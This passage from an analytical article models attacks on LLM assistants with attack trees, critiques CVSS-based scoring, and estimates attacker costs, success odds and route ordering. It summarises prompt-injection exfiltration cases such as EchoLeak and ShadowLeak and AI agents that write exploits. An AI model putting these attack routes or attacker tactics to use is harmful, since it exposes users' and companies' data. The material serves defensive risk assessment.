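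  - Compromise the LLM's session (sequential AND)
    - Precondition: weak authentication, poor separation of users, incomplete sandboxing, or memory that the system does not clear
    - Execution: take over a session, plant a session ID that the attacker knows, or read cached data
  - Extract records from the model (sequential AND)
    - Precondition: the attacker can query a model that has memorised records
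    - Execution: reconstruct text from the training data, or infer facts about a patient
  - Find out whether a particular patient's records were in the training data

Cached data are results the system keeps from earlier queries to save time. If the cache does not separate users properly, one patient's text can appear in another person's session. The last two branches have no counterpart in the company assistant's tree. They apply only if the hospital has trained its model on real records, since the model itself can then leak data.

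### Routes missing from the leakage tree

None of the branches that Nagaraja and Bahsi describe and score involves a failed retrieval filter, an exposed store or server-side request forgery. The badly separated cache is the closest to a failed filter because it gives one user another's data, but the fault is in the cache, not in the search for records.

The modelled system could have all three weaknesses. The check on which patients' records the orchestrator may fetch for a given user might fail. One of the interfaces to the platform that holds the records might be open, as at McKinsey. The orchestrator also sends requests to outside services, and an attacker might be able to redirect one to an internal address.

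The gap probably comes from how the trees were built. In earlier work, Nagaraja and Bahsi went through the system diagram with STRIDE, a checklist of six broad types of threat, and added threats from ATLAS, the OWASP list and conventional security. Every node in the trees comes from the resulting list. STRIDE's "information disclosure" type covers an open database, but the database only becomes a branch if someone asks how the disclosure would happen.

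Before the hospital adds any defences, the missing routes do not affect the score, because the existing branches already have the highest possible exploitability, 3.89. But if the hospital later reduced every branch in the tree to 1.62, an exposed store that anyone could read would keep the goal at 3.89, and the analyst would not know because the store is not in the tree.

### Scoring a leaf

The exploitability of a leaf is

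*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

The analyst chooses a rating for each of the four factors, and CVSS version 3.1 supplies a fixed weight for each rating. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, defines them as follows:

| Factor | What it describes | Ratings and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (*AV*) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical access 0.20 |
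| Attack complexity (*AC*) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (*PR*) | The access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (*UI*) | Whether someone else must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The weights for privileges are those for an attack whose damage stays within one security domain, which Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout.

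Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the leaf "take over a user's account" as an attack that is possible over the network, has low complexity, and needs only low privileges and no action by anyone else. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84. If the attacker needed no privileges, it would be 3.89.

For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published flaw in other software that involves a similar technique and already has a CVSS score, then copy its four ratings. If several flaws fit, they use the easiest to exploit, and if none fits, they adapt the ratings of a similar one. This gives an analyst numbers before there is anything to measure, and others can check where each number came from.

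However, FIRST tells analysts to score a flaw as if the attacker had already found it. A score of 3.89 for "take over a user's computer" therefore means the step is easy if the computer has a suitable flaw, but doesn't show whether it has one. The score would also leave out the months of research behind an attack like EchoLeak.

The formula also has no place for test results. In the web-search experiments, planted text succeeded much more often against some models than others, but copying a published flaw's ratings directly would give every model the same exploitability. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* warns more generally that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that analysts should not rely on it alone to assess risk.

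### From the leaves to the goal

The scores combine as MATRA's ratings do: an OR node takes the highest score among its children, and an AND node takes the lowest.

Nagaraja and Bahsi work through one path in full, a prompt injection that alters medical care:

- Alter medical care by prompt injection (sequential AND): 3.89
  - Precondition: gain control of what reaches the model (OR): 3.89
    - Take over a user's account: 2.84
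    - Take over a user's computer: 3.89
    - Misuse one's own account: 2.84
    - Steal an API key, a code that gives software access to the system: 2.07
    - Intercept the web session: 2.22
  - Execution: inject instructions (OR): 3.89
    - Directly, in a prompt: 3.89
    - Indirectly, through a translator, a knowledge base or a tool: 3.89

The preconditions also affect the execution score. If most of them have low attack complexity, the analyst rates the execution's complexity as low, and otherwise as high. Here four of the five have low complexity, so the execution score stays at 3.89.

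Impact is scored only at the root of the attack tree. CVSS assigns a weight of 0.56 to a high impact on confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) or availability (*A*), and 0 if there is no impact. The impact score is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]. Altering care is mainly a loss of integrity, so its impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. Adding the exploitability score gives about 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 (rounding rule from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*). Leaking records is a loss of confidentiality, which has the same weight, so a path with the same exploitability also scores 7.5.

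There are two reasons to add impact only at the root. First, the same step can serve different goals. A stolen session may lead to a wrong prescription or to a leak, and it is equally hard to steal either way. Second, if the analyst added 3.60 at both the precondition and the execution, the path would score about 11.1, above the maximum of 10, because a single harm to the patient would be counted twice.

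### What the defences change

In this method, a defence lowers a leaf's score by changing one or more of its four ratings. Multi-factor login raises the privileges needed to take over an account from low to high, which lowers that leaf's score from 2.84 to 1.23. Adding short-lived sessions also raises the complexity, which lowers the score to 0.71. Logging, alerts and regular key replacement leave the score unchanged because they help the hospital notice or contain an attack but don't make any individual attempt harder.

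Some of these changes match the CVSS definitions only loosely. FIRST reserves "high" privileges for something like an administrator's control, and a thief who gets around a multi-factor login doesn't need to be an administrator. The rating here means "considerably harder". FIRST also wants site-specific defences to go into a separate environmental score, not the base score. The formula is the same, so the hospital's figures would not change, but they aren't comparable with the published base scores of products.

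Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four packages of defences for the injection path:

| Package | Preconditions | Execution | Whole path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Protect execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
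| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting the computers achieves little because the attacker can use an account instead. Hardening all five preconditions gives the lowest score. Adding human approval does not lower it further, because the path can't score higher than its hardest stage, which is already at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage of the method because it keeps a hospital from paying twice for the same reduction. They would still consider human approval for dangerous actions as a last safeguard. That seems right, because the minimum rule, like MATRA's scoring, doesn't count the protection a second barrier adds.

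The table omits one combination the method allows, human approval together with the protections on execution. Using both lowers the execution score, and therefore the path score, to 1.62 without any work on the five preconditions.

The position of indirect injection matters more. In this tree, every injection first needs one of the five preconditions. But the sender of the EchoLeak email had not taken over an account or a computer, and someone who plants text in an outside knowledge base would not need to either. If indirect injection becomes a separate branch with no precondition and keeps its score of 3.89, hardening all five preconditions, the package that looked best before, leaves the result at 3.89. Protecting execution lowers it to 2.22, whether or not the hospital also hardens the preconditions. Adding human approval, which looked redundant before, lowers it further to 1.62.

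The fall from 7.5 to 5.3 applies to only one path. Three other branches of the same tree have an exploitability of 3.89, so the goal of altering care stays at 7.5 until the hospital addresses those too. The leakage goal also stays at 7.5 if the hospital addresses only prompt injection.

Nagaraja and Bahsi hold the impact constant when they compare packages, so their comparison cannot show the benefit of limiting the data a session can reach, another useful defence against data theft. FIRST allows a low confidentiality rating when the amount or kind of data lost is limited. If a clinician's session could reach only a few records of little sensitivity, an analyst might choose that rating, which has a weight of 0.22 instead of 0.56. The base score of an untreated leakage path would then be 5.3, as low as after hardening every precondition.

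### The cost of a defence

The cost levels in the table run from 1 to 4 and combine engineering work, new infrastructure, the daily running of the defence and its effect on users:

| Level | Typical work | Effect on users | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change of settings by one engineer | None | Separate, marked channels for instructions and data |
| 2 | A small new service or library | A minor extra step for some | Limits on what each role may do |
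| 3 | Work by several teams on several services | Noticeable friction, some training | Multi-factor login |
| 4 | A programme for the whole organisation | Large changes to how people work | Human approval of high-impact actions |

These are costs to the defender, whereas the $20,000 in Schneier's tree for the safe was what the thief would pay for a bribe. This method does not estimate the attacker's costs, which can be low even when the defence is expensive.

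The cost levels are ranks, so a level 4 defence does not necessarily cost twice as much as a level 2 one. Nagaraja and Bahsi wanted to find the greatest reduction "per unit cost", but dividing by a rank does not give a meaningful result. The ranges for whole packages can also mislead. Protecting users' computers is rated 3 for cost, while hardening all five preconditions is rated 2–3, even though the larger package includes the smaller one. A hospital would need to list the individual defences and estimate the staff time or money each requires.

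Marking the boundary between instructions and data is the cheapest defence in the study, with a cost of 1, and the least convincing. It raises the complexity of execution to high, which cuts the path's exploitability score from 3.89 to 2.22. Adding the other lightweight protections on execution does not lower the score further. A model can still follow injected instructions despite the marks, which are only more tokens in its input. Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned the reduction by judgement and did not test it on a model. A hospital that bought only this defence would see its overall CVSS score fall from 7.5 to 5.9, with little assurance that injections had become rarer.

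### Thirteen of fifteen branches score 7.5

Nagaraja and Bahsi score 15 branches across the three trees and give 13 of them a 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session to alter care (5.9) and flooding the assistant with prompts (6.5). Every scored leakage branch gets a 7.5, so a hospital can't use the scores to decide which of them to address first.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) had predicted this kind of trouble in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They rated 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems and found little variation in the scores. They had three language models propose the ratings, then checked the reasoning themselves. The models may have caused some of the uniformity, although the procedure exactly reproduced the known CVSS ratings of seven out of nine older flaws.

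Nagaraja and Bahsi answer that CVSS can distinguish between attacks once an analyst combines single steps into paths. Their own results before treatment suggest that combining steps instead hides differences. The five preconditions for prompt injection have four different scores, from 2.07 to 3.89, and the OR node keeps only the highest. The more children an OR node has, the more likely one of them has the maximum possible score.

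They acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to their choice of cases: they picked serious attacks that work over a network against an undefended system, and gave each goal one high impact. They regard the score as a tool for comparing defences. They point out that the trees still show where the weak points are, and that two branches scoring 7.5 may need entirely different repairs. They also expect CVSS 4.0 to make finer distinctions.

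This is a fair defence of using the method to compare a path before and after treatment, since the scores fall from 7.5 to 5.3. But a hospital usually has to decide which path to treat first, and it needs other information to do that.

The same two researchers offer one in a companion study. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, rate the likelihood of an attack from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain), according to the technical effort and the knowledge of medical procedures that it takes. For the goal of altering care, the two methods compare like this:

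| Route | Path exploitability | CVSS base score | Likelihood, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3.89 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Badly managed LLM sessions | 3.89 | 7.5 | 3–4 |
| Errors in the orchestrator | 3.89 | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Tampering with the model | 3.89 | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Intercepting the web session | 2.22 | 5.9 | 3 |

The likelihood ratings separate four routes that have the same CVSS score. They also change the order, since interception has the lowest CVSS score but is rated at least as likely as orchestrator errors or tampering. The companion study's ranking is more believable here, because tampering with a model requires access to its files or training process, which a hospital would expect few attackers to have. However, the ratings rest on the researchers' judgement, which they had not yet checked with outside experts. The study also analyses only the goal of altering care, so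 it gives no likelihoods for the leakage branches.

### When most of the preconditions are hard

The rule that bases the complexity of execution on the majority of preconditions has a more serious fault than clustering. Suppose an attack has three possible preconditions, each scored 3.89, and the hospital makes two of them complex, lowering their scores to 2.22. The attacker can still use the third, so the OR node correctly stays at 3.89. But because two of the three preconditions are now complex, the rule makes execution complex too, which lowers both its score and the path's to 2.22. The base score falls from 7.5 to 5.9, although nothing has changed for an attacker who uses the third precondition.

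It can happen in the healthcare tree too. If the hospital protects accounts and computers but does nothing about its own staff, three of the five preconditions are complex, including interception, which already was. The rule gives the path a score of 2.22. But both steps are as easy as before for a dishonest clinician who types a harmful prompt into the assistant, so the score should be 2.84.

If equal numbers of preconditions are complex and simple, the rule also gives "complex". Nagaraja and Bahsi call this conservative, but it errs towards understating the danger, whereas a conservative assumption in risk assessment normally overstates it. In their example with two preconditions, hardening just one reduces the execution score from 2.84 to 1.62.

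The rule can also lower a path's score when a system has more weaknesses. The injection path starts with four simple preconditions and one complex one. If an analyst found three more complex ways in, there would be four of each, the tie would make execution complex, and the path's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22. Under the ordinary rule for OR nodes, an extra option can never make an attack harder.

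The remedy is to follow each precondition through to execution separately and then take the easiest route:

*E*(path) = max over *i* of min(*E*(*pᵢ*), *E*(*V* given *pᵢ*)),

where *pᵢ* is a precondition and *V* is the execution step, with the complexity that this precondition leaves behind. For the four packages in the table, this calculation gives the same path scores as before, so the rule did no damage in that example. It would matter for a hospital that hardened some of its preconditions and not others, as most would.

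### Whether non-experts can read the trees

Many of the ratings depend on people outside the security team who know how a ward works and what the consequences of a leaked record would be. Nagaraja and Bahsi hope that a shared attack tree will help security, software and machine-learning teams work together, and they cite a study suggesting that such trees are accessible to non-experts.

For *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) gave the same 90-minute lecture to two groups of students at Leiden University. The 53 students in one group studied computer science and had about three years of programming experience on average. The 49 in the other mostly studied law, governance or policy and had about two and a half months. The students then answered questions about existing trees and drew their own.

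| Questions about | Limited background, correct | Computer science, correct |
|---|---|---|
| The root | 91% | 89% |
| Leaves | 40% | 70% |
| Defences | 51% | 61% |
| Attack vectors | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

The groups did about equally well at turning a written description into a tree. By Schiele and Gadyatskaya's measures, 62% and 65% reproduced the original. The trees they invented were of similar quality, and both groups found the method useful. The only statistically significant difference was on leaves, which is a problem for a scoring method like this one, where every score starts at a leaf. Even among the computer scientists, fewer than half of the answers about attack vectors were correct.

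Other evidence is mixed. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* that 25 participants understood the trees well, but all of them had a technical background. In an earlier experiment by Lallie and colleagues with the closely related fault trees, computer scientists did much better than others. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suspect that jargon caused the gap, since some of those trees had labels such as "sshd_bof(1,2)". They deliberately chose trees without technical terms.

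The study's participants were also volunteers with better grades than their classmates, working at home with the lecture slides, and their trees had no numbers. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a hospital manager could help draw a tree in plain language after a short course, but much weaker evidence that the manager could check a leaf called "KV-cache leakage" with an exploitability of 2.84, or notice that a majority rule had lowered the score above it.

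## The four routes compared in one tree

Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores for the healthcare assistant were nearly all the same, so they could not show which route an attacker would prefer. A comparison needs all four routes in one tree, with a cost and a likelihood for every leaf. The documented cases supply the structure:

| Case and route | Access needed | Victim's action | Steps that must all succeed | Exit channel | Known cost or time | Repair |
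|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: injection | None | Ask a matching question | 6 | Image, relayed by Teams | About three months of research | Microsoft's fix on its own servers |
| SearchLeak: injection, with SSRF as the way out | None | Click a link | 5 | Image, relayed by Bing | Not published | Microsoft's fix on its own servers |
| Open WebUI: failed retrieval filter | An account | None | 2 | The search results | Not published | A new version that each operator must install |
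| Copilot Chat: failed exclusion rule | An employee's own login | None | 2 | None, as users could already read the emails | An ordinary question | Microsoft's configuration update |
| Lilli: exposed store | None | None | 3 | The reply to the attacker's request | Two hours and $20 | A block on the open interfaces |
| Copilot Studio: SSRF as the way in | A login | None | 5 | The chat | Not published | Microsoft's fix on its own servers |

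The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. EchoLeak has the most, but once Aim had found the chain, another attempt took only an email. Only two of the attacks have a published cost or time, and the figures aren't comparable because the three months were researchers' labour, while CodeWall's $20 covered only the model bill.

Researchers or customers discovered all six weaknesses. Nobody has published how many similar products resisted the same attempts, so the cases show that each route is possible but not how often it succeeds.

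Data can also leave through a channel the company cannot see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the company's monitoring of browsers and computers could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported.

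Repairs can also take time to reach everyone. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft began deploying a patch for the Copilot Chat fault within three hours of logging it, but the fix was still rolling out more than two weeks later. An analyst should therefore lower a leaf's likelihood when the repair reaches the system being assessed, not when the vendor announces it.

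### A tree for a support assistant

Suppose a small company sells accounting software online. Anyone can open an account for $20 and ask a support assistant questions. The assistant reads the support inbox, searches a shared store of all customers' support records, and can contact a customer's web service to test a connection. The attacker wants other customers' records.

Each line below gives the attacker's cost and the chance of success. All the figures are illustrative.

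- Goal: obtain other customers' support records (OR)
  - Prompt injection (sequential AND): $260, 17.1%
    - Place a message where the assistant will read it: $10, 95%
    - The model obeys and collects the records: $200, 30%
    - The data leaves through an exit channel: $50, 60%
  - Failed retrieval filter (sequential AND): $520, 15%
    - Open an account: $20, 100%
    - Find a gap in the filter: $500, 15%
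  - Exposed store (sequential AND): $25, 4.75%
    - Find the store open: $20, 5%
    - Read it: $5, 95%
  - Server-side request forgery (sequential AND): $420, 10%
    - Open an account (the same one): $20, 100%
    - Reach an internal service: $300, 20%
    - Use its credential: $100, 50%

Injection, for example, costs $10 + $200 + $50 = $260 and has a 95% × 30% × 60% = 17.1% chance of succeeding. The exposed store is the cheapest route, and injection is the most likely to succeed.

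If the routes are independent, an attacker who tries all four has about a 40% chance that at least one works. Trying all four costs $1,205 instead of $1,225, because the filter and SSRF routes use the same account.

Opening an account is a shared leaf, which Budde and Stoelinga showed can make bottom-up calculations wrong. Here it affects only the cost, because opening an account always works. If the company rejected half of all applicants, the filter route's chance of success would fall to 7.5% and SSRF's to 5%. Treating the two routes as independent would give a 12.1% chance that at least one works, but the true figure is 11.75%, because a rejected applicant loses both.

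### Many victims or one

Dividing a route's cost by its probability gives the average cost of a success:

| Route | Cost | Probability | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed store | $25 | 4.75% | $526 |
| Prompt injection | $260 | 17.1% | $1,520 |
| Failed retrieval filter | $520 | 15% | $3,467 |
| Server-side request forgery | $420 | 10% | $4,200 |

This ratio suits a criminal who will take any company's records. With $25,000, the criminal could check the stores of a thousand similar companies and expect to read 47 or 48 of them. The same money would pay for 96 injection attempts, of which about 16 would succeed.

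The ratio is misleading for an attacker who wants one particular company's records. For $526 that attacker could check the company's store 21 times, but if it is closed the first time, it will be closed the other 20. The chance of success stays at 4.75% unless the company later makes a mistake. Repeating an injection is more useful, because a model may respond differently to a new message. However, a product that has resisted one attempt is more likely to resist the next.

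*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) draws a similar distinction between expected cost, which suits an attacker with many similar targets, and maximum cost, which suits one with a single attempt and a fixed budget. In an example with two components, each has a 50% chance of failing by accident, and an attacker can shut down the system by spending 10 on a component that has failed. An attacker who must choose in advance must spend 20 on both components for a 75% chance of success. An attacker who can first see which components have failed has the same chance of success but spends at most 10, and 7.5 on average.

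The support assistant's attacker can also sometimes check before paying for a step. If the store turns out to be closed, the attacker doesn't pay the $5 to read it, so an attempt costs $20.25 on average. The average cost of an SSRF attempt falls from $420 to $340 because the attacker pays for the $100 step only after reaching an internal service. SSRF then costs $3,400 per success, slightly less than the filter's $3,467.

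Reusing work helps an attacker with many targets even more. Suppose the attacker spends the $200 for getting the model to obey only once, on wording that works equally well against other companies with the same assistant. An injection then costs $60 + $200 / *n* per target across *n* companies. With seven or more companies, its cost per success is below the store's $526. But the outcomes would no longer be independent, because one change to the model could make the wording fail at every company.

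### The order of attempts against a single target

An attacker with one target and enough money for every route still has to decide which to try first. Suppose route 1 costs *c*₁ and succeeds with probability *p*₁, and likewise for route 2. The attacker pays for the second attempt only if the first fails, so the expected costs of the two orders are

*c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) × *c*₂ and *c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂) × *c*₁.

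Subtracting *c*₁ + *c*₂ from both leaves −*p*₁*c*₂ and −*p*₂*c*₁. Trying route 1 first is therefore cheaper when *p*₁*c*₂ > *p*₂*c*₁, which is the same as

*p*₁ / *c*₁ > *p*₂ / *c*₂.

The attacker should start with the route that has the highest probability of success per dollar. For example, trying the store and then injection costs $273 on average, while the opposite order costs $281. The rule also works for more than two routes, because swapping any two adjacent routes that are in the wrong order lowers the expected cost.

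| Route, in order | Probability gained per $100 | Total spent so far | Chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed store | 19 points | $25 | 4.75% |
| Prompt injection | 6.6 points | $285 | 21.0% |
| Failed retrieval filter | 2.9 points | $805 | 32.9% |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.5 points | $1,205 | 39.6% |

The last row assumes that the attacker already has the account. An attacker who follows this order and stops at the first success spends $952 on average, compared with $1,085 in the reverse order. The overall chance of success is the same in both orders.

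This order also matches the ranking by cost per success, because probability per dollar is the inverse of cost per success. Here, though, the order only determines which route the attacker tries next. The attacker pays for each route once and doesn't rely on an average over many victims.

The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, but a company that has locked its store may well have a sound filter too. Suppose half of all companies are careless, with twice the success probabilities in the tree, and the other half are impossible to break into. Each route's average chance of success is unchanged, but the chance that at least one route works falls from 40% to 33%. If the other three routes fail, the company is probably a careful one, so the chance for SSRF is about 6%, not 10%. Independence also fails if a clumsy attempt alerts the company, which is a reason to try quiet routes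 early.

A fixed budget can also change the choice of routes. An attacker with $750 who follows the table can't afford the filter after trying the store and injection, which together give a 21% chance of success. Trying SSRF instead of the filter brings the total to $705 and raises the chance to 29%. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method handles such cases by computing the whole Pareto front of cost and probability. In a case study of an oil pipeline, which measured cost as attack time, two neighbouring attacks on that front had maximum times of 541 and 546. The first had about a 5% chance of causing a leak, and the second was certain to cause one.

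### What changes after each repair

Suppose the company first closes the store completely. It then restricts the assistant's exit channels, which lowers the chance that data leaves from 60% to 5% and the chance of a successful injection from 17.1% to 1.4%. The table also includes the exit repair by itself:

| Repairs | Cheapest route | Likeliest route | Lowest cost per success | Chance that at least one route works |
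|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Store, $25 | Injection, 17.1% | Store, $526 | 39.6% |
| Store closed | Injection, $260 | Injection, 17.1% | Injection, $1,520 | 36.6% |
| Exits restricted | Store, $25 | Filter, 15% | Store, $526 | 28.2% |
| Both | Injection, $260 | Filter, 15% | Filter, $3,467 | 24.6% |

Closing the store makes the cheapest attack more than ten times as expensive but lowers the overall chance of theft by only 3 points. Restricting the exits lowers that chance by over 11 points, but the cheapest attack still costs $25. Closing the store is therefore the better first repair against criminals who scan thousands of companies, while restricting the exits is better against a determined rival.

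After both repairs, injection is still the cheapest route, at about $18,000 per success. A company that looked only at minimum cost would keep working on injection, even though an attacker is now over ten times as likely to get in through the filter.

### How far a leaf must move to change the ranking

The least certain leaf is whether the model obeys. If its probability is *p*, injection succeeds with a probability of 0.95 × *p* × 0.6 = 0.57*p*. This equals the filter's 15% when *p* is about 26%, so a small drop from the assumed 30% would make the filter the likeliest route. The same method gives the turning points for other leaves, with everything else unchanged:

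| Leaf | Assumed | Turning point | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys, probability | 30% | Below 26% | The filter becomes the likeliest route |
| Model obeys, probability | 30% | Above 87% | Injection has the lowest cost per success |
| Gap in the filter, probability | 15% | Above 17.1% | The filter becomes the likeliest route |
| Store open, probability | 5% | Above 18% | The store becomes the likeliest route |
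| Store open, probability | 5% | Below 1.7% | Injection has the lowest cost per success |
| Model obeys, cost | $200 | Below $30 | Injection has the lowest cost per success |
| Gap in the filter, cost | $500 | Below $59 | The filter has the lowest cost per success |

The store would keep its lead in cost per success even if the probabilities were far off, because its own would have to fall by about two-thirds to change the result. Injection's rank as the most likely route is less certain. Published success rates for injection range from zero to over 70%, depending on the model and the setting, so the company can't settle this ranking without testing its own assistant. If the model followed injected instructions only 2% of the time, injection would be the least likely of the four routes.

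### Where real figures come from

Tests are the most direct source for the injection leaves. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester, developed mainly at Google, that looks for injection weaknesses in an agent. The tester starts from a description of the agent's tools, proposes ways for planted text to cause harm, tries them and uses the results to choose the next tests. About half of its attacks succeeded, and each weakness cost $2 or less to find.

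That half should not go directly into the tree as the chance that the model obeys. The tester writes both the planted text and the user's question, but an outsider can't control the question. The tester also returns to weaknesses that have already worked, which raises the average. As in the web-search experiments, the rate also covers the exit, and not all the harms are data theft.

ASPIRE's records of individual stages are more useful for an attack tree. They show whether the agent retrieved the planted text, planned to act on it, called the tool and caused the effect, and these stages correspond closely to leaves. In one illustration, text planted in a calendar reached the agent in all four tests and led to an email in two. Four tests are too few for a reliable estimate, because two successes out of four are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 93%.

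Scans are better suited to the exposed store, provided the company scans its own systems. A clean scan does not rule out the attack at that leaf. The Stack quotes CodeWall's founder as saying that outside security testers had also missed the flaw in Lilli.

The effect of a clean scan depends on how many open stores the scanner would catch. If it catches 60% of them, a 5% chance that the store is open becomes

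(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1%.

That is still above the turning point of 1.7%, so the store keeps the lowest cost per success. A scanner that catches 70% would lower the chance to about 1.6%, and injection would then have the lowest cost per success.

Severity scores are a poor source of probabilities, as the dispute over SearchLeak's click showed, but the individual CVSS ratings can help identify leaves for the tree. A flaw that requires privileges needs a leaf for getting an account, and one that requires user interaction needs a leaf for the click.

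Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, and experts may pay too much attention to whatever is new. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, of the security company SRLabs, tested an AI assistant after reading about Lilli. They argue that the most severe flaws are often in the surrounding infrastructure and unrelated to prompt injection. They sell such tests, but Lilli and Copilot Studio fit their description. An analyst who knows LLMs better than databases could ask a database administrator to estimate the store's leaves.

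### Attack graphs with recorded success rates

A shared record of how often each attack works would reduce the need for judgement. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents the beginnings of such a record and a tool that uses it. The tool draws attack graphs for applications with several LLM agents. In an attack graph, several paths may pass through the same step.

The analyst first describes the application as a list of facts: which agents receive outside text, which agents pass data to each other, which model each one uses and which safeguards are missing. ATAG then applies rules to these facts. One rule marks an agent as open to injection if it takes outside input, its model has a recorded weakness and nothing cleans the input. ATAG looks up the recorded success rate for each weakness, multiplies the rates along each path and sorts the paths by the result. If the company adds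 an agent, the analyst can update the facts and run ATAG again.

One of the two test applications answers email, much like the support assistant. One agent coordinates four others, which fetch the messages, sort them, rank them by urgency and write replies. In the modelled attack, a first email gets the application to reveal its internal instructions. A second gets it to search the inbox for confidential messages and reply to the attacker with extracts.

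ATAG reproduced the attacks on both applications using rules that Gandhi and colleagues had written for these attacks. This shows that the rules work, but not that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of.

The record of success rates was still small, with 44 entries for 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the researchers' own experiments. One entry gives a 64% success rate for an attack on a version of Llama 3 through a poisoned document. A company whose assistant runs on a newer model would probably find no entry for it.

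The multiplication also has the problem with shared steps that Budde and Stoelinga describe. In the email application, the last step's conditions all depend on the first injection, so multiplying their scores counts that injection four times and produces ten factors for six different steps. If every step worked 80% of the time, the product would be about 11%, ignoring the extra scores that ATAG can give its rules. Counting each step once gives 26%.

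The rule for the final theft requires the attacker to have obtained the internal instructions first. Knowing them helps, but an attacker could send the second email without them. Requiring this step makes the path look less likely than it is, so ATAG's output is more useful for finding branches than for estimating probabilities.

### AI agents and the price of a leaf

Several leaves in the tree mainly require skilled work, which AI agents are making much cheaper. *Mako* (2026) describes an agent that solved 104 web security exercises for $479 in model use, or $4.61 each. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a team of agents tried to exploit 869 software flaws. The team succeeded 157 times with the open-weight model GLM-5.3, at an average of $20.91 per case, and 129 times with GPT-5.5, at an average of $35.43.

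These results are easy to convert into the cost per success:

| Model | Successes per $1,000 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, in DoGNAVY-Exploit | 18.94 | $53 |
| GLM-5.3, in DoGNAVY-Exploit | 8.64 | $116 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.19 | $239 |

The older GLM-5.2 gave the most successes for the money. An attacker with many targets might prefer it, while one with a single target might pay more for GLM-5.3. Both models are open-weight, so attackers can run them on their own computers, where no provider can monitor or block the attacks.

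Four leaves in the support assistant's tree are mainly skilled work: getting the model to obey ($200), finding a gap in the filter ($500), reaching an internal service ($300) and using its credential ($100). If each cost $21, as a case did with GLM-5.3, or $5, as in *Mako*, the costs per success would be:

| Route | Original tree | Skilled work at $21 a step | Skilled work at $5 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
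| Exposed store | $526 | $526 | $526 |
| Prompt injection | $1,520 | $474 | $380 |
| Failed retrieval filter | $3,467 | $273 | $167 |
| Server-side request forgery | $4,200 | $620 | $300 |

At $5 a step, the open store goes from the cheapest route per success to the most expensive, although nothing about it has changed. Cheaper skilled work lowers costs most on routes where skill was the main expense, and checking for an open store took little skill.

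The table keeps the original probabilities, which could be too high or too low. These tests all gave the agents something to exploit, but a real filter may have no gap, and an agent might cost much more to run before it gives up. The model costs also exclude the work of building the agent. However, agents like CodeWall's might make finding a gap more likely as well as cheaper.

Evidence now comes from real attacks too. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server, along with data taken from victims. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, identified what the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an attack, all without human involvement. Two months earlier, the same researchers said they had not seen a fully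 autonomous attack system in use.

For the filter route, this means splitting "find a gap" into two leaves under an OR node, one for a new flaw and one for a known flaw that the company has not yet repaired. The known flaw is especially relevant to software like Open WebUI, which each operator has to update, and its likelihood depends largely on how quickly the operator does so. Riley describes two flaws in print management software that were exploited soon after disclosure. Security researchers used LLMs to produce working attacks within one day, and a criminal campaign that hit hundreds of organisations came four days after disclosure.

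Suppose a company installs updates once a week and a flaw becomes public at a random time during the week. If a working attack takes one day to develop, it will arrive before the update in six cases out of seven. If it takes four days, that falls to three cases out of seven. Daily updates would fix the flaw before the attack arrived in both cases.

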